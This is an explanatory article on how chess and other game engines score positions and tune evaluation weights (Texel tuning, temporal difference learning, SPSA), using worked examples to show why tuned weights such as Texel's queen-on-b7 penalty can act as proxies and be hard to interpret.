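# Reading learned preferences from the tuned evaluation functions of game engines

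## How a game engine scores a position

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess, checkers or backgammon. Most engines have an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking ahead, and a search, which works through possible moves and replies and uses those scores to pick a move. In the classic design, the programmer chooses measurable properties of a position, called terms or features. The evaluation function multiplies each term by a number, called its weight, and adds the results. A typical term in chess is a doubled pawn, which is a pawn that shares a file with another pawn of its own colour.

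Programmers at first set the weights by judgement. Many now use automatic tuning, which adjusts the weights until the scores predict results better or the program plays better. Tuning can produce a weight that nobody intended, which raises the question of whether the weight shows what the program has come to favour. This question also matters to developers of language models, who train networks to give scores and want to know what those networks have learned to reward.

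With perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, but finding out which means following every line to the end. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) puts the number of lines from the starting position at about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. An engine therefore stops early and uses an evaluation function to estimate how good the position is. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a thesis about a chess engine of that name, notes that this estimate can be crude because the score only has to rise as the chance of winning rises, and that programmers usually don't know the exact relation between the two.

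### A position scored by hand

Shannon's paper contains an early evaluation function. If Δ stands for White's count minus Black's, the score f is:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns. An isolated pawn has no friendly pawn on the files beside it, and a backward pawn has fallen behind its neighbours and cannot safely catch up. M is the number of legal moves. A positive total means that White stands better. Ten extra legal moves are worth one pawn on this scale, though Shannon described 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates. The king's weight of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else.

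Engines usually work in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) gives a small evaluation function with a pawn at 100, a knight at 310, a bishop at 320, a rook at 500 and a queen at 900. It also has a piece-square table, which adds a bonus or penalty for the square a piece stands on. For a knight, the table adds 20 on e4, in the centre, and subtracts 50 in a corner, so a knight is worth 330 on e4 and 260 in the corner.

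Suppose White has a king, a rook, a knight on e4 and four healthy pawns. Black has a king, a rook, a bishop and four pawns, two of them doubled. The score in this example counts only Klein's piece values, the single table entry for the knight, and Shannon's half-pawn penalty, applied once to the doubled pair.

| Term | White | Black | White minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 500 | 500 | 0 |
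| Knight against bishop | 310 | 320 | −10 |
| Four pawns | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Knight on e4 | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Doubled pawns | 0 | −50 | +50 |
| Total | 1,230 | 1,170 | +60 |

Black is ahead by a tenth of a pawn on material alone. Adding the other two terms puts White ahead by a little more than half a pawn.

Klein uses one table for all the pieces to keep the example short. Engines commonly keep a separate table for each type of piece, since a good square for a knight may be a terrible one for a king. The tables also take little computation to use. In the lecture notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), the program adds the entry for the new square after each move and subtracts the entry for the old one. If White's knight moves from e4 to g5, where Klein's entries are +20 and +5, the program lowers the score by 15 and doesn't need to recount anything else.

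### Minimax and quiet positions

A score for the current position does not yet give a move. For that the engine uses minimax, a procedure that assumes each side will choose what is best for itself by the same evaluation. Say that White has two moves, A and B, and that Black has two replies to each. The engine scores the four positions at the end:

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | What Black will allow |
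|---|---|---|---|
| A | +120 | −40 | −40 |
| B | +30 | +20 | +20 |

Black wants the score low, so A is worth −40 to White and B is worth +20, and White plays B. Move A leads to the best position on the tree and has a higher average, but White would reach that position only if Black blundered. White picks the move that maximises the minimum of f over Black's replies. A deeper search repeats the same alternation of maximum and minimum, and engines save time by using alpha-beta search, which skips branches that cannot change the answer. In Klein's test position, it cut the number of positions visited from 46,828 to 9,050.

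Stopping a search after a fixed number of moves can produce a misleading score. In Lai's example, the last move searched is a queen taking a pawn. The evaluation function counts the extra pawn and scores the position as good, at +1 with Shannon's values. But another pawn defends the captured one and can take the queen on the next move, so the score should be −8. Searching one move deeper does not solve the problem, because the same error can occur at the new stopping point.

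The remedy is quiescence search. When the engine reaches its depth limit, it keeps searching, but only captures and perhaps a few other forcing moves, and it calls the evaluation function once the position is calm. Lai reports that all programmers include captures of a more valuable piece but disagree about checks, promotions and other captures. Including more of these moves leaves less time to search ordinary ones, but if the engine leaves out too many, some of the blunders return.

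Reading preferences from weights requires accounting for the search as well, because both affect which moves a program plays. Shannon wanted the evaluation function to cover advantages that last beyond the search's reach, and left out forks and discovered checks because looking ahead finds those anyway. A program with no term for forks will still fork a king and queen whenever it can. It will also give up its queen, the most valuable piece after the king, if the search finds that it wins more in return.

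### Middlegame and endgame weights

Shannon thought that different phases of the game needed different programs. Later engines found a smoother solution, and the source code of Stockfish 12, a 2020 version of the leading open-source chess engine that Debian distributes with its operating system, shows how it works. Nearly every term has two weights, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame. The program adds up two totals, mg and eg, and blends them:

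score = [mg × p + eg × (P − p)] / P

Here p is the phase of the game, which starts at P with all the pieces on the board and falls to 0 as they come off. A rook on an open file (a file without pawns) earns 48 in the middlegame and 27 in the endgame, so it earns 37.5 when p is halfway between P and 0. A bishop on a long diagonal with a clear line to the centre earns 45 in the middlegame and 0 in the endgame. These values are in internal units, not centipawns, and the program divides them by the endgame value of a pawn before printing them.

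The middlegame and endgame weights can differ a great deal. In a 2022 copy of Stockfish's *pawns.cpp*, the file that scores pawns, a doubled pawn lowers the score by 11 in the middlegame and 51 in the endgame, and an isolated pawn lowers it by 1 and 20. One term in Stockfish 12 even changes sign. It applies to a knight that has few targets and sits on an outpost (an advanced square that enemy pawns cannot attack) on the wing. Its weight is −7 in the middlegame and +36 in the endgame, so even this single term can count for or against the knight, depending on how many pieces are left.

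### The parts of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation

Lai's thesis describes the evaluation function that Stockfish used in 2015, when it was the strongest chess engine in the world. The function had nine parts.

| Part | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces on the board, with adjustments for combinations such as a pair of bishops |
| Piece-square tables | The square each piece stands on, whatever the other pieces are doing |
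| Pawn structure | Passed, isolated, opposed, backward and unsupported pawns, and levers (pawns in contact with enemy pawns) |
| Piece-specific evaluation | Features of one type of piece, such as a knight on an outpost or a rook on an open file |
| Mobility | The number of moves each piece has, leaving out squares that less valuable enemy pieces control |
| King safety | The number and closeness of attackers, the pawn shelter and the right to castle |
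| Threat | Penalties for undefended pieces and bonuses for defended ones |
| Space | Safe empty squares on a player's own side |
| Draw-ish-ness | Combinations of material that often end in draws, which pull the score towards zero |

Most of this calculation is addition, and a reader can take each weight as the value the engine gives a feature. The last part, however, multiplies the score instead of adding to it. King safety, at least in the 2020 code, is even further from simple addition. The program adds up points of danger around the king, squares the total and divides by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty. A weakly defended square near the king adds 185 points of danger, but a reader can't take that number as the penalty for the square, because the penalty depends on how much danger there already is. If the danger already stands at 1,000, the square adds about 99 units to the penalty;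 if it stands at 2,000, the same square adds about 189.

### Which programs a person can read

Stockfish's older evaluation is the most detailed of the readable ones. For any position, Stockfish 12 can print a table with separate lines for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other terms, split by colour and by phase. Texel, a chess engine that gave its name to a tuning method, also has named terms, as does Chinook, the checkers program from the University of Alberta. KnightCap, a chess program from the late 1990s, only just counts as readable, because it has 5,872 hand-designed features by Lai's count. A person could look up what any one of them means, but there are too many to keep in mind at once.

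TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, and Giraffe instead use neural networks, in which layers of simple units combine the inputs and pass the results on. Giraffe's 363 inputs have plain meanings, such as the coordinates of a bishop or the number of squares a rook can travel, but the values computed from them do not. The network mixes the inputs many times, and no single number inside it is the penalty for a doubled pawn, even if the network has in effect learned one.

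Stockfish 12 contains both hand-written terms and a neural network. By default, it scores most positions with the network and uses the hand-written terms mainly when one side is far ahead. Someone who read only the named weights would therefore be studying a part of the program that often doesn't affect the choice of move.

### Strength, and three meanings of preference

Programmers usually judge a change to an engine by whether the engine wins more, which they measure in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players corresponds to an expected score. In the usual formula, a player rated D points higher is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives about 75%, and a lead of 26 points, the gain Lai measured for the basic form of a new search method, gives about 54%. Ratings can only be compared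 within the same pool of players. They also measure only strength, so a cautious engine and a reckless one can have the same Elo.

People describe an engine's character by what it "prefers", a word with at least three uses. One use refers to a weight. In Shannon's formula a doubled pawn counts −0.5, and the sign and size of that weight look like a dislike of doubled pawns.

"Preference" can also refer to a ranking of two positions. Suppose White can win a pawn by a capture that doubles White's own pawns. The extra pawn adds 100 centipawns and the doubling subtracts 50, so the evaluation function ranks the resulting position above one with neither change. The program therefore favors the capture, even though the formula penalizes doubled pawns.

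"Preference" can also refer to a strategic disposition, a stable tendency to choose one kind of position or plan over another, which shows up only in play. A program that scores doubled pawns at −0.5 might still have them more often than its rivals over a thousand games, perhaps because its mobility term rewards the files that open up when pawns leave them. Establishing a disposition takes many games, so it would be convenient if the weights, which take seconds to look up, revealed it.

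Shannon thought that a program's evaluation function determined its style of play, up to a point. He predicted that if the function put high values on positional weaknesses, "a positional-type player results", but he had no games to support this. The link is easy to believe in the extreme case. Klein writes that a program with a powerful search and an evaluation that only counts material becomes a "pawn snatcher", which grabs pawns and fails wherever a position calls for judgement. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, were more careful about the link. They studied a neural network that had learned chess by playing itself, worked out how much weight human concepts such as king safety carried in predicting its scores, and treated those weights as a "surrogate" for its style. They separately measured which moves it favoured in a given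 position.

Klein also describes a case in which a program changed its move without any change to its weights. In the second game of the 1997 match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue, the computer played the quiet 37.Be4 instead of 37.Qb6, which went after a pawn. Kasparov suspected human help, since other programs of the day seemed always to go after the pawn. Klein gave the position to Rebel 8.0, a commercial program from 1996, on a modern machine. At first Rebel also went after the pawn, and Be4 was not among its four best lines. After a few hours of search with the same evaluation function, it switched to Be4.

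## How the weights are tuned

Texel tuning and temporal difference learning adjust the weights to predict the results of games, while Stockfish's developers adjusted them to win more games. These two targets can lead to different values for the same weight, so anyone interpreting the weights needs to know which target was used.

### Texel tuning

In January 2014 Tom Likens started a thread on a computer chess forum titled *How Do You Automatically Tune Your Evaluation Tables*. Peter Österlund, who wrote the chess engine Texel, replied by describing his method. He took 64,000 very fast games between versions of Texel that he had already run to test earlier changes. From these he extracted every position except those in the opening book and those where the engine had found a forced mate. That left about 8.8 million positions, or about 140 per game. He labeled each position with the result of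 its game: 1 if White won, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if Black won.

The tuner turns each score into a predicted result with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Ks/400))

Here s is the score in centipawns after a quiescence search, and K is a constant. This is the Elo formula for expected results, with the score in place of the rating difference. Österlund set K to 1.13, the value that best fitted Texel's existing weights, and never changed it. With that K, the formula predicts a result of 0.5 for a score of 0, about 0.66 for +100 and about 0.88 for +300.

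The tuner then measures how wrong the predictions are. If R is the actual result and N the number of positions, the error is the average squared difference:

E = (1/N) Σ (Rᵢ − pᵢ)²

The position scored by hand in the previous section came out at +60, which gives a predicted result of 0.596. The position adds 0.163 to the sum if White won the game, 0.009 if the game was drawn, and 0.356 if White lost.

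Österlund reduced E with a simple local search, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Texel's Tuning Method* gives as a short routine. The tuner raises one weight by 1 and recalculates E over all the positions. If E falls, it keeps the change. If not, it tries lowering the weight by 1 instead. If neither change reduces E, it leaves the weight as it was. It then goes on to the next weight, and repeats the whole round until no single step reduces E. The search only finds a local minimum, so a better set of weights may exist further away.

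Suppose the tuner raises the doubled-pawn penalty from 50 to 51. The example position now scores +61, and its prediction rises by 0.0016. If White won, this makes the error for that position slightly smaller, and otherwise slightly larger. The tuner keeps the new penalty only if the total over all 8.8 million positions falls. For a term that the formula simply adds, and that counts xᵢ times in position i, the weight comes to rest roughly where

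Σ (Rᵢ − pᵢ) pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) xᵢ = 0

In words, the positions where the term applies must turn out about as well, on average, as their full scores predict, with close positions counting the most. The weight therefore corrects for everything else in the formula. If the mobility term already accounts for most of the harm that doubled pawns do, little remains for the doubled-pawn weight to capture. Österlund listed this as an advantage, because the programmer no longer has to keep the terms from overlapping, but it also makes a single weight harder to interpret on its own.

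Texel had about 400 weights, and the tuner could usually find a minimum within six hours on a 16-core computer. Österlund guessed that CLOP, a tool that tunes by playing matches, would need at least ten years for the same job. He then measured each improvement over 32,000 games:

| Change | Elo gained |
|---|---|
| Opening most of the evaluation weights to the tuner | 24.6 |
| Opening more weights, in three stages | 4.0, 5.8 and 2.8 |
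| Taking new positions from the latest games | 12.8 |
| Putting back positions first removed as noisy | 39.4 |
| Separate queen tables for middlegame and endgame | 10.2 |
| Total | 99.6 |

A lead of 99.6 Elo corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. Österlund did not know whether the gain came from the method or from Texel's old weights being unusually bad, and he did not expect gains of that size again. More than half of the gain came from the two changes to the training positions.

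Nearly twenty years earlier, Buro's *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (1995) had been the first to use logistic regression for a game, Othello. Logistic regression uses the same kind of curve as Österlund's method, but it picks the weights that make the observed results most likely, while his method minimises squared error. Álvaro Begué, who had outlined a likelihood version in the same forum discussion, wondered whether the two methods would produce very different weights.

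Buro compared three ways of fitting weights for his program Logistello. The version tuned by logistic regression scored 61.8% against one with a quadratic formula and 55.3% against one that used Fisher's linear discriminant, an older method for separating two classes. Only results above 59% were significant by Buro's test, so the advantage over Fisher's method is less certain. Logistic regression also copes with terms that are either present or absent, such as the right to castle, because it does not assume that terms follow a bell curve. Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* traces the idea through the chess engines Gosu, Gaviota and Junior before Österlund's post made it popular.

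### Temporal difference learning

Texel tuning compares the evaluation of every position with the game's final result. That result can be a misleading measure of an early position, since a player may stand well at move 10 and lose to a blunder at move 40. Temporal difference learning also uses the predictions made between the position and the end of the game. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way, and Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver adapted the method to chess in *KnightCap*.

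Let J(xₜ) be the predicted result in position xₜ, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The temporal difference is the change from one prediction to the next:

dₜ = J(xₜ₊₁) − J(xₜ)

At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of the last prediction. The standard algorithm, TD(λ), then changes the weights w as follows:

w ← w + α Σₜ ∇J(xₜ) [ Σⱼ₌ₜ λ^(j−t) dⱼ ]

Both sums run up to the last difference in the game. α sets the step size. ∇J(xₜ) is how much the prediction changes with each weight, which for a simple weighted sum is the value of each term. The KnightCap paper misprints dⱼ in the inner sum as dₜ, but its formula for λ = 1 follows only with dⱼ.

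The term in square brackets is the correction for one position. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far into the future that correction extends. Suppose a program predicts +0.2, then +0.3, then −0.1, and then loses, for a result of −1.

| Position | Prediction | Change to the next | Correction, λ = 0 | Correction, λ = 0.7 | Correction, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.62 | −1.2 |
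| 2 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.03 | −1.3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.90 | −0.9 |

With λ = 0, each prediction moves only towards the next one, so the first prediction goes up even though the program lost. With λ = 1, each prediction moves towards the final result, much as in Texel tuning. With λ = 0.7, later changes still count, but their share falls by 30% with each further move. For position 2, the sum is −0.4 + 0.7 × (−0.9) = −1.03.

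Now suppose the program had a doubled pawn in positions 2 and 3 but not in position 1, and the weight for doubled pawns was still zero. With α = 0.01, the weight changes by 0.01 × (−1.03 − 0.90), or about −0.019, so the evaluation function now slightly penalizes doubled pawns. The doubled pawn may have had nothing to do with the loss. Over many games, such chance changes cancel out, but if doubled pawns regularly occur alongside another weakness that the evaluation function doesn't measure, the penalty remains.

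TD(λ) needs one more change to work in a chess engine, because minimax takes its score from the end of the best line, not from the position on the board. Baxter and colleagues therefore applied TD(λ) to those end positions, called leaves, and named the result TDLeaf(λ). Suppose White has no doubled pawns now but would have them at the end of the best line. TD(λ) would not adjust the doubled-pawn weight after such a position, but TDLeaf(λ) would, because that weight contributed to the score.

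From the same starting point, KnightCap gained about 500 rating points in some 300 games with TDLeaf(λ), but only 200 when it searched just as deeply but learned from the positions on the board. In *TDLeaf(λ)*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver attribute this to how much the leaves of a chess search differ from the positions in the game. They also tried both methods on a backgammon network that TD(λ) had already trained. After 50,000 more games, neither version played measurably better than the original.

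### SPSA in Stockfish

Stockfish's developers tuned its weights using match results instead of prediction. *Stockfish's tuning method*, posted in 2011 by Joona Kiiski under the name zamar, explains their approach. If a weight stands at 100, the tuner plays a version with 80 against a version with 120. If 120 wins, the tuner moves the weight 0.002 of the way towards 120, to 100.04, and then plays again.

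Tuning one weight at a time would take far too long, so Kiiski tuned between 7 and 35 at once. If three weights are all 100, the tuner might draw random changes of +15, −10 and +12. It then plays a version with weights of 115, 90 and 112 against one with the opposite changes, whose weights are 85, 110 and 88. If the first version wins, the three weights become 100.03, 99.98 and 100.024.

A single win is weak evidence about any of the three weights, because the change to the first may have won the game even though the second moved in the wrong direction. The tuner draws new nudges every time, and over tens of thousands of games the effects of the other weights tend to cancel, so each weight drifts in the direction that wins more often. Rémi Coulom, who wrote CLOP, replied that the method resembled an established algorithm, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation).

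Fishtest, the system in which volunteers' computers test changes to Stockfish, now offers SPSA to anyone who wants to tune a value. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* gives a simplified form of the update:

w ← w + c × r × (wins − losses)

To tune a weight w, the tuner plays two games between a version of the engine that uses w + c and one that uses w − c. If one version wins more games, the tuner moves w toward that version's value by r × c for each extra win. With c = 20 and r = 0.002, as in Kiiski's example, one extra win moves the weight by 0.04. Both c and r shrink during the run, so the weights move a lot at first and then settle.

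Kiiski's version had no such shrinking, and its weights did not settle. The important weights approached good values while the minor ones took "a random walk". Once the important weights stopped improving, the random walk began to weaken the engine, so someone had to choose when to stop the run. Runs of 30,000 to 100,000 games still added 40 to 70 Elo in total. But an engine tuned this way can contain weights that drifted at random, and these look no different from the rest. Fishtest's instructions still warn that tuning many values at once produces random change.

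A reader also can't credit the tuner with the ranking of squares in a piece-square table, which the programmer set. Kiiski found it hopeless to tune each entry separately, because a single entry affects the results too little. The developers instead gave the tuner two controls per table, one that adds the same amount to every entry and one that stretches all the entries in proportion. The tuner could use these to widen the differences between squares in a knight's table, but not to reorder them.

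According to Fishtest's current instructions, a value can by default move only between zero and twice its starting point. Unless the developer sets a wider range, a bonus can shrink to zero but cannot become a penalty, and a value that starts at zero cannot move at all. A weight's sign may therefore reflect what the programmer believed before tuning began.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish 16 removed these hand-written weights in June 2023 and now scores positions with neural networks instead. Developers now also use tuning to adjust the search. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) records a November 2025 change that retuned the search for a new network. The change failed its test in fast games but passed in slower ones, so which settings win depends on how long the engine has to search.

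### Predicting a result and winning a game

Österlund's biggest concern about his method was that correlation does not imply causation. Tuning might lead an engine to score positions highly because they are correlated with winning, even though steering towards them does not help it win.

He had no chess example when he raised this, so the one here is hypothetical. Suppose that when a king is in the centre during the middlegame, its player is usually far ahead and safe from attack. If no other term captures that safety, a tuner that minimises prediction error will give the central king a bonus. The bonus improves predictions for the recorded games, but an engine that plays with it may move its king into the centre while the opponent still has a full attacking force, and lose. SPSA would tend to remove the bonus, because the version with the larger bonus would lose more matches.

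Österlund's test games showed that Texel got much stronger, so most of its tuned weights cannot have been harmful. The concern is about particular weights, because a rise in Elo from the whole set does not show that each weight reflects something worth having.

Tuning by matches has the advantage of testing the weights together with the search. A penalty for a danger that the search always detects in time may predict results well without improving the engine's play. Match tuning doesn't favour keeping such a penalty, but may not remove it either, because nothing pushes a useless weight back towards zero. Tuning by prediction has the advantage when there are many weights, because each position in a Texel run adds information about every term that counts in it, while a whole game in an SPSA run produces only one win, loss or draw from which to adjust all the weights.

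Temporal difference learning is a prediction method, but its target is partly the engine's own later predictions, which may be wrong in the same way. The engine also chooses its moves using the weights it is learning, so changing them alters the games that follow. When the evaluation is a weighted sum, TD(λ) has been proven to end near the best possible weights, but the proof assumes that the weights do not affect the choice of moves. Baxter and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails otherwise, and KnightCap's weights did affect its moves.

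Tuning an engine to win games works well only if its opponents are well chosen. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, told Kiiski in a reply that he disliked tuning an engine against itself. He compared it to a tennis player with a weak backhand who practises against a copy of himself and learns to hit every ball to that backhand, which fails when he meets a left-hander. Hyatt preferred to test against several different opponents so that the engine would learn what worked against all of them.

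A third target is imitation, which Buro calls move adaptation. The tuner searches for weights that make the engine choose the moves that experts chose. The team behind Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue, tuned its evaluation this way. According to the wiki's history, two of Chinook's developers tried the same approach for checkers in 1990 but found no weights as good as the ones they had tuned by hand.

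### KnightCap's 308 games

The games used for training can matter as much as the target, and KnightCap is the best-documented case. Baxter and colleagues set every weight in its evaluation function to zero except the piece values, which were 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen. They put the program on the Free Internet Chess Server under the name "WimpKnight", where it played people and computers. It made no short-term tactical errors but had no positional knowledge. After 25 games without learning, its rating was 1650 (standard deviation about 50), the level of a fair club player.

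KnightCap then began learning with TDLeaf(λ), with λ set to 0.7. In three days and 308 games, its rating rose to 2150, about the level of a human master. (The companion paper on TDLeaf gives 2110.) Two repeat runs reached a similar level, though one took nearly twice as many games, partly because the program was short of memory. The rating then levelled off. KnightCap had no opening book, so it repeatedly played into the same weak lines.

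The researchers fixed the pawn at its initial value so that they could read every other weight as a multiple of a pawn. When they let it vary in another run, it fell by less than 7% over 1,764 games, so fixing it hardly mattered. They also adjusted the training because a prediction can rise just because the opponent has blundered, and they did not want KnightCap to learn to rely on blunders. They set every rise to zero unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move, and left every fall unchanged. In the example above, an unforeseen reply would change the first difference from +0.1 to 0. KnightCap's weights are therefore not a neutral forecast of its results, since the training used every fall but only some of the rises.

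*Learning To Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2001) plots the weights for castling and doubled pawns over about 550 games of one of the repeat runs, with separate curves for the opening, middlegame and ending. A pawn is worth 10,000 on this scale, and the plots stop at 1,000 for castling and 200 for doubled pawns. The bonus for castling therefore never exceeded a tenth of a pawn, and the penalty for a doubled pawn never exceeded a fiftieth, whereas Shannon's penalty was at least 25 times as large.

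KnightCap's small penalty for doubled pawns doesn't establish that they mattered little to its play. Other terms may have carried part of the penalty, its opponents may have failed to exploit the weakness, or 550 games may have been too few. Small weights also had a large effect in this program. With every weight except material at zero, KnightCap scored positions with equal material the same, so even a fiftieth of a pawn was enough to decide between them. Baxter and colleagues give this as one reason KnightCap improved so fast.

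The starting values mattered a great deal. In another experiment the researchers set every weight, including those of the pieces, to the value of one pawn. In the best of three attempts, KnightCap's rating began at about 1250 and reached only 1550 after more than 1,000 games. The researchers could not say whether the weights would ever have reached good values. Starting from hand-chosen weights worked slightly better than starting from material alone, with a peak rating of 2632 against 2575 on a different server, though they call these figures very noisy.

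Part of the explanation may be that some terms seldom apply. The hand-chosen weights gave a very high value to an "unstoppable pawn", one that the opponent cannot prevent from becoming a queen. Such a pawn rarely appears at the end of a search line, so the program has few chances to learn its value. Fishtest's instructions describe the same problem with SPSA, in which rarely used values can be difficult to move at all. A low weight can mean that the feature is unimportant, or only that it was rare and its weight began near zero.

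Baxter and colleagues also had KnightCap learn by playing itself, starting from material values alone, for 600 games, about twice as many as in the main experiment. This version scored 11 points out of 100 against the one that had learned on the server, a gap of about 360 Elo. Chess has no dice, so a program that always picks the same move in the same position plays many similar games against itself. The two copies also misjudge the same positions. On the server, stronger opponents kept forcing KnightCap into positions it had misjudged, and the opposition got harder as the program improved because players there tend to pick opponents near their own level.

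Self-play can still work in chess. Texel was tuned successfully using only games between versions of itself. But it started with a complete set of sensible weights and had 64,000 games to learn from, over a hundred times as many as KnightCap had in its self-play run. Don Beal and Martin Smith also got reasonable piece values from about 2,000 self-play games, which included some random moves for variety.

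### Mistakes, noise and missing draws

Buro warned against tuning only on games between strong players. Good Othello players all know that corners are valuable and fight for them, so in their games the corners tend to be balanced and have little statistical connection to winning. A statistical method would therefore assign a small weight to one of the most important features of the game.

Buro used about 60,000 games that early versions of Logistello and another program, Rev, had played over two years. The games began from every possible seven-move opening, most of which gave one side an advantage. The programs had only five to ten minutes per game and sometimes blundered away a corner. These blunders provided the contrast needed for the regression, but they also made the final result a poor label for earlier positions. Buro reduced that problem by having a program solve positions 20 moves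 from the end and by correcting obvious errors in the database.

Gaps in an engine's chess knowledge can also affect its weights. Österlund gives the example of king, bishop and knight against a lone king, which is a difficult win. If an engine lacks the knowledge to win this ending, all its games that reach it finish as draws, and the tuner gets the lowest error by scoring the ending as a draw. That score accurately predicts this engine's results, even though correct play wins. The engine may then avoid an ending it should aim for, so later training games will contain even fewer examples that could correct the mistake.

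Partial knowledge can grow in the same way. Suppose an engine rewards mobility but has no bonus for owning both bishops. Because bishops are mobile, the engine will win more often than it loses when it has both, and the tuner will give the pair a bonus. In the next set of games, the engine avoids trading a bishop without good reason and wins more with the pair, so the bonus may rise again. The 12.8 Elo that Texel gained from fresh positions is consistent with this explanation, although Österlund did not test it.

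Peter Österlund's largest single gain in tuning Texel, 39.4 Elo, came from including positions he had first thrown out. He had excluded them because their quiescence scores differed too much from the scores a full search had given during the game, and he expected them to add only noise. But the engine has to score such positions all the time during a search, so it helps to get them right on average.

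*Choosing positions for Texel's Tuning Method*, a 2016 report on another chess engine, Zurichess, found something similar. Each run tuned the weights on two million positions and tested them against a fixed earlier version. When the tuner left out captures and the few positions before them, the new weights lost 23, 36 and 49 Elo in three runs. With those positions included, the results ranged from a loss of 4 Elo to a gain of 10.

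Removing drawn games had a stranger effect. These are the tuned piece values from the first run of each kind, in the engine's internal units:

| Piece | Middlegame, draws included | Middlegame, draws removed | Endgame, draws included | Endgame, draws removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 7,075 | 7,091 | 6,106 | 28,519 |
| Knight | 51,312 | 56,023 | 31,556 | 117,904 |
| Bishop | 53,813 | 60,280 | 35,639 | 126,203 |
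| Rook | 75,629 | 80,018 | 65,955 | 219,046 |
| Queen | 183,804 | 238,436 | 108,108 | 369,596 |

With drawn games removed from the data, the endgame values rose to between three and five times their former size, while most of the middlegame values changed little. A likely reason is that an extra pawn in the endgame often leads only to a draw, so a small advantage predicts the result far more strongly when draws are left out.

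The engine's strength barely changed. With draws included, the three runs gained 8, 3 and 2 Elo against the earlier version, and with draws removed, the differences were 0, −2 and −4. But an endgame pawn was worth nearly five times as much in one set of weights as in the other, so someone comparing them could easily mistake the effect of removing draws for a change in how the engine plays.

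## What unexpected weights reveal

Once tuning had made Texel almost 100 Elo stronger, Peter Österlund read through the new weights and found several that made little sense as chess. The Chessprogramming wiki reprints his examples:

| Feature | Weight in centipawns | Why it looks odd |
|---|---|---|
| White queen on b7 or g7 in the middlegame | −128 | A queen there attacks Black's position from close up |
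| White king on b8 in the middlegame | +200 | The king stands on Black's back rank |
| White knight on a8 in the middlegame | −223 | Corners are bad for knights, but Klein's table subtracts only 50 |
| Winning a pawn race | +157 | One side can promote a pawn to a queen and the other cannot |

Programmers write about the weights that surprise them, so these four are no guide to how sensible Texel's other weights were.

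An odd weight can be correct, in which case the programmer has learned something about the game. It can also be a proxy for something that tends to accompany the feature but that the evaluation function does not measure. Or the feature may be so rare that only a few games determined its weight, and new games would produce a different one. Texel applies the weight whichever explanation is right. For example, it takes 128 centipawns off any middlegame position with a white queen on b7, but it is unclear whether the queen's square makes those positions bad.

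### The poisoned pawn

Österlund's hypothesis about the queen involves "poisoned pawns", which are dangerous to take. In the early middlegame, a queen almost always reaches b7 by capturing one. Black attacks the queen with a rook from b8, the queen has to move away, and the rook takes White's pawn on b2. A quiescence search that looks only at captures misses this because the rook's first move is not a capture, so Texel would score White as a pawn ahead just before White gives the pawn back. A penalty of 128 cancels the extra pawn and subtracts a little more, perhaps for the moves the queen wastes.

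A queen that reaches b7 for some other reason gets the same penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the positions with a queen on b7 are poisoned-pawn cases and should score 150 centipawns lower than the other terms give them, while the remaining 10% should score 70 higher.

| Position | Share | Correct adjustment | Fitted weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen has just taken a poisoned pawn | 90% | −150 | −128 | 22 too high |
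| Queen is on b7 for another reason | 10% | +70 | −128 | 198 too low |

The tuner must use one weight for both groups, and the squared error is smallest at their weighted average, 0.9 × (−150) + 0.1 × 70 = −128. (Texel measures error in predicted results, not centipawns, so its minimum would be only near this value.) Changing the weight from zero to −128 cuts the average squared error from 20,740 to 4,356, even though −128 is wrong for every position it applies to.

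The two errors affect play differently. Scoring a poisoned-pawn position 22 points too high will seldom change the engine's move. But when a queen on b7 is really worth +70, the engine scores it at −128, so it will usually choose another move unless its search is deep enough to find what the queen gains there.

Österlund had not tested the hypothesis. He suggested giving Texel a separate rule for poisoned pawns, which would also be a good test. In the invented example, a rule that caught every poisoned-pawn case would let the weight for b7 rise from −128 to about +70. If the weight stayed near −128, the explanation would be wrong. Until someone runs such a test, the most likely explanation is that the weight is a proxy for poisoned pawns, mainly because the penalty is close to the value of the pawn that White is about to lose. Österlund gives one value for both b7 and g7, so the table probably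 mirrors left and right, and captures on b7 may have helped set the penalty for a queen on g7 that is attacking a castled king.

He did not explain the other three weights. The knight may be a similar case. A knight often reaches a8 by capturing a rook in the corner, and the opponent then traps it there. With Klein's value of 310 for a knight, −223 is about the weight that tuning would produce if the opponent won the trapped knight 72% of the time.

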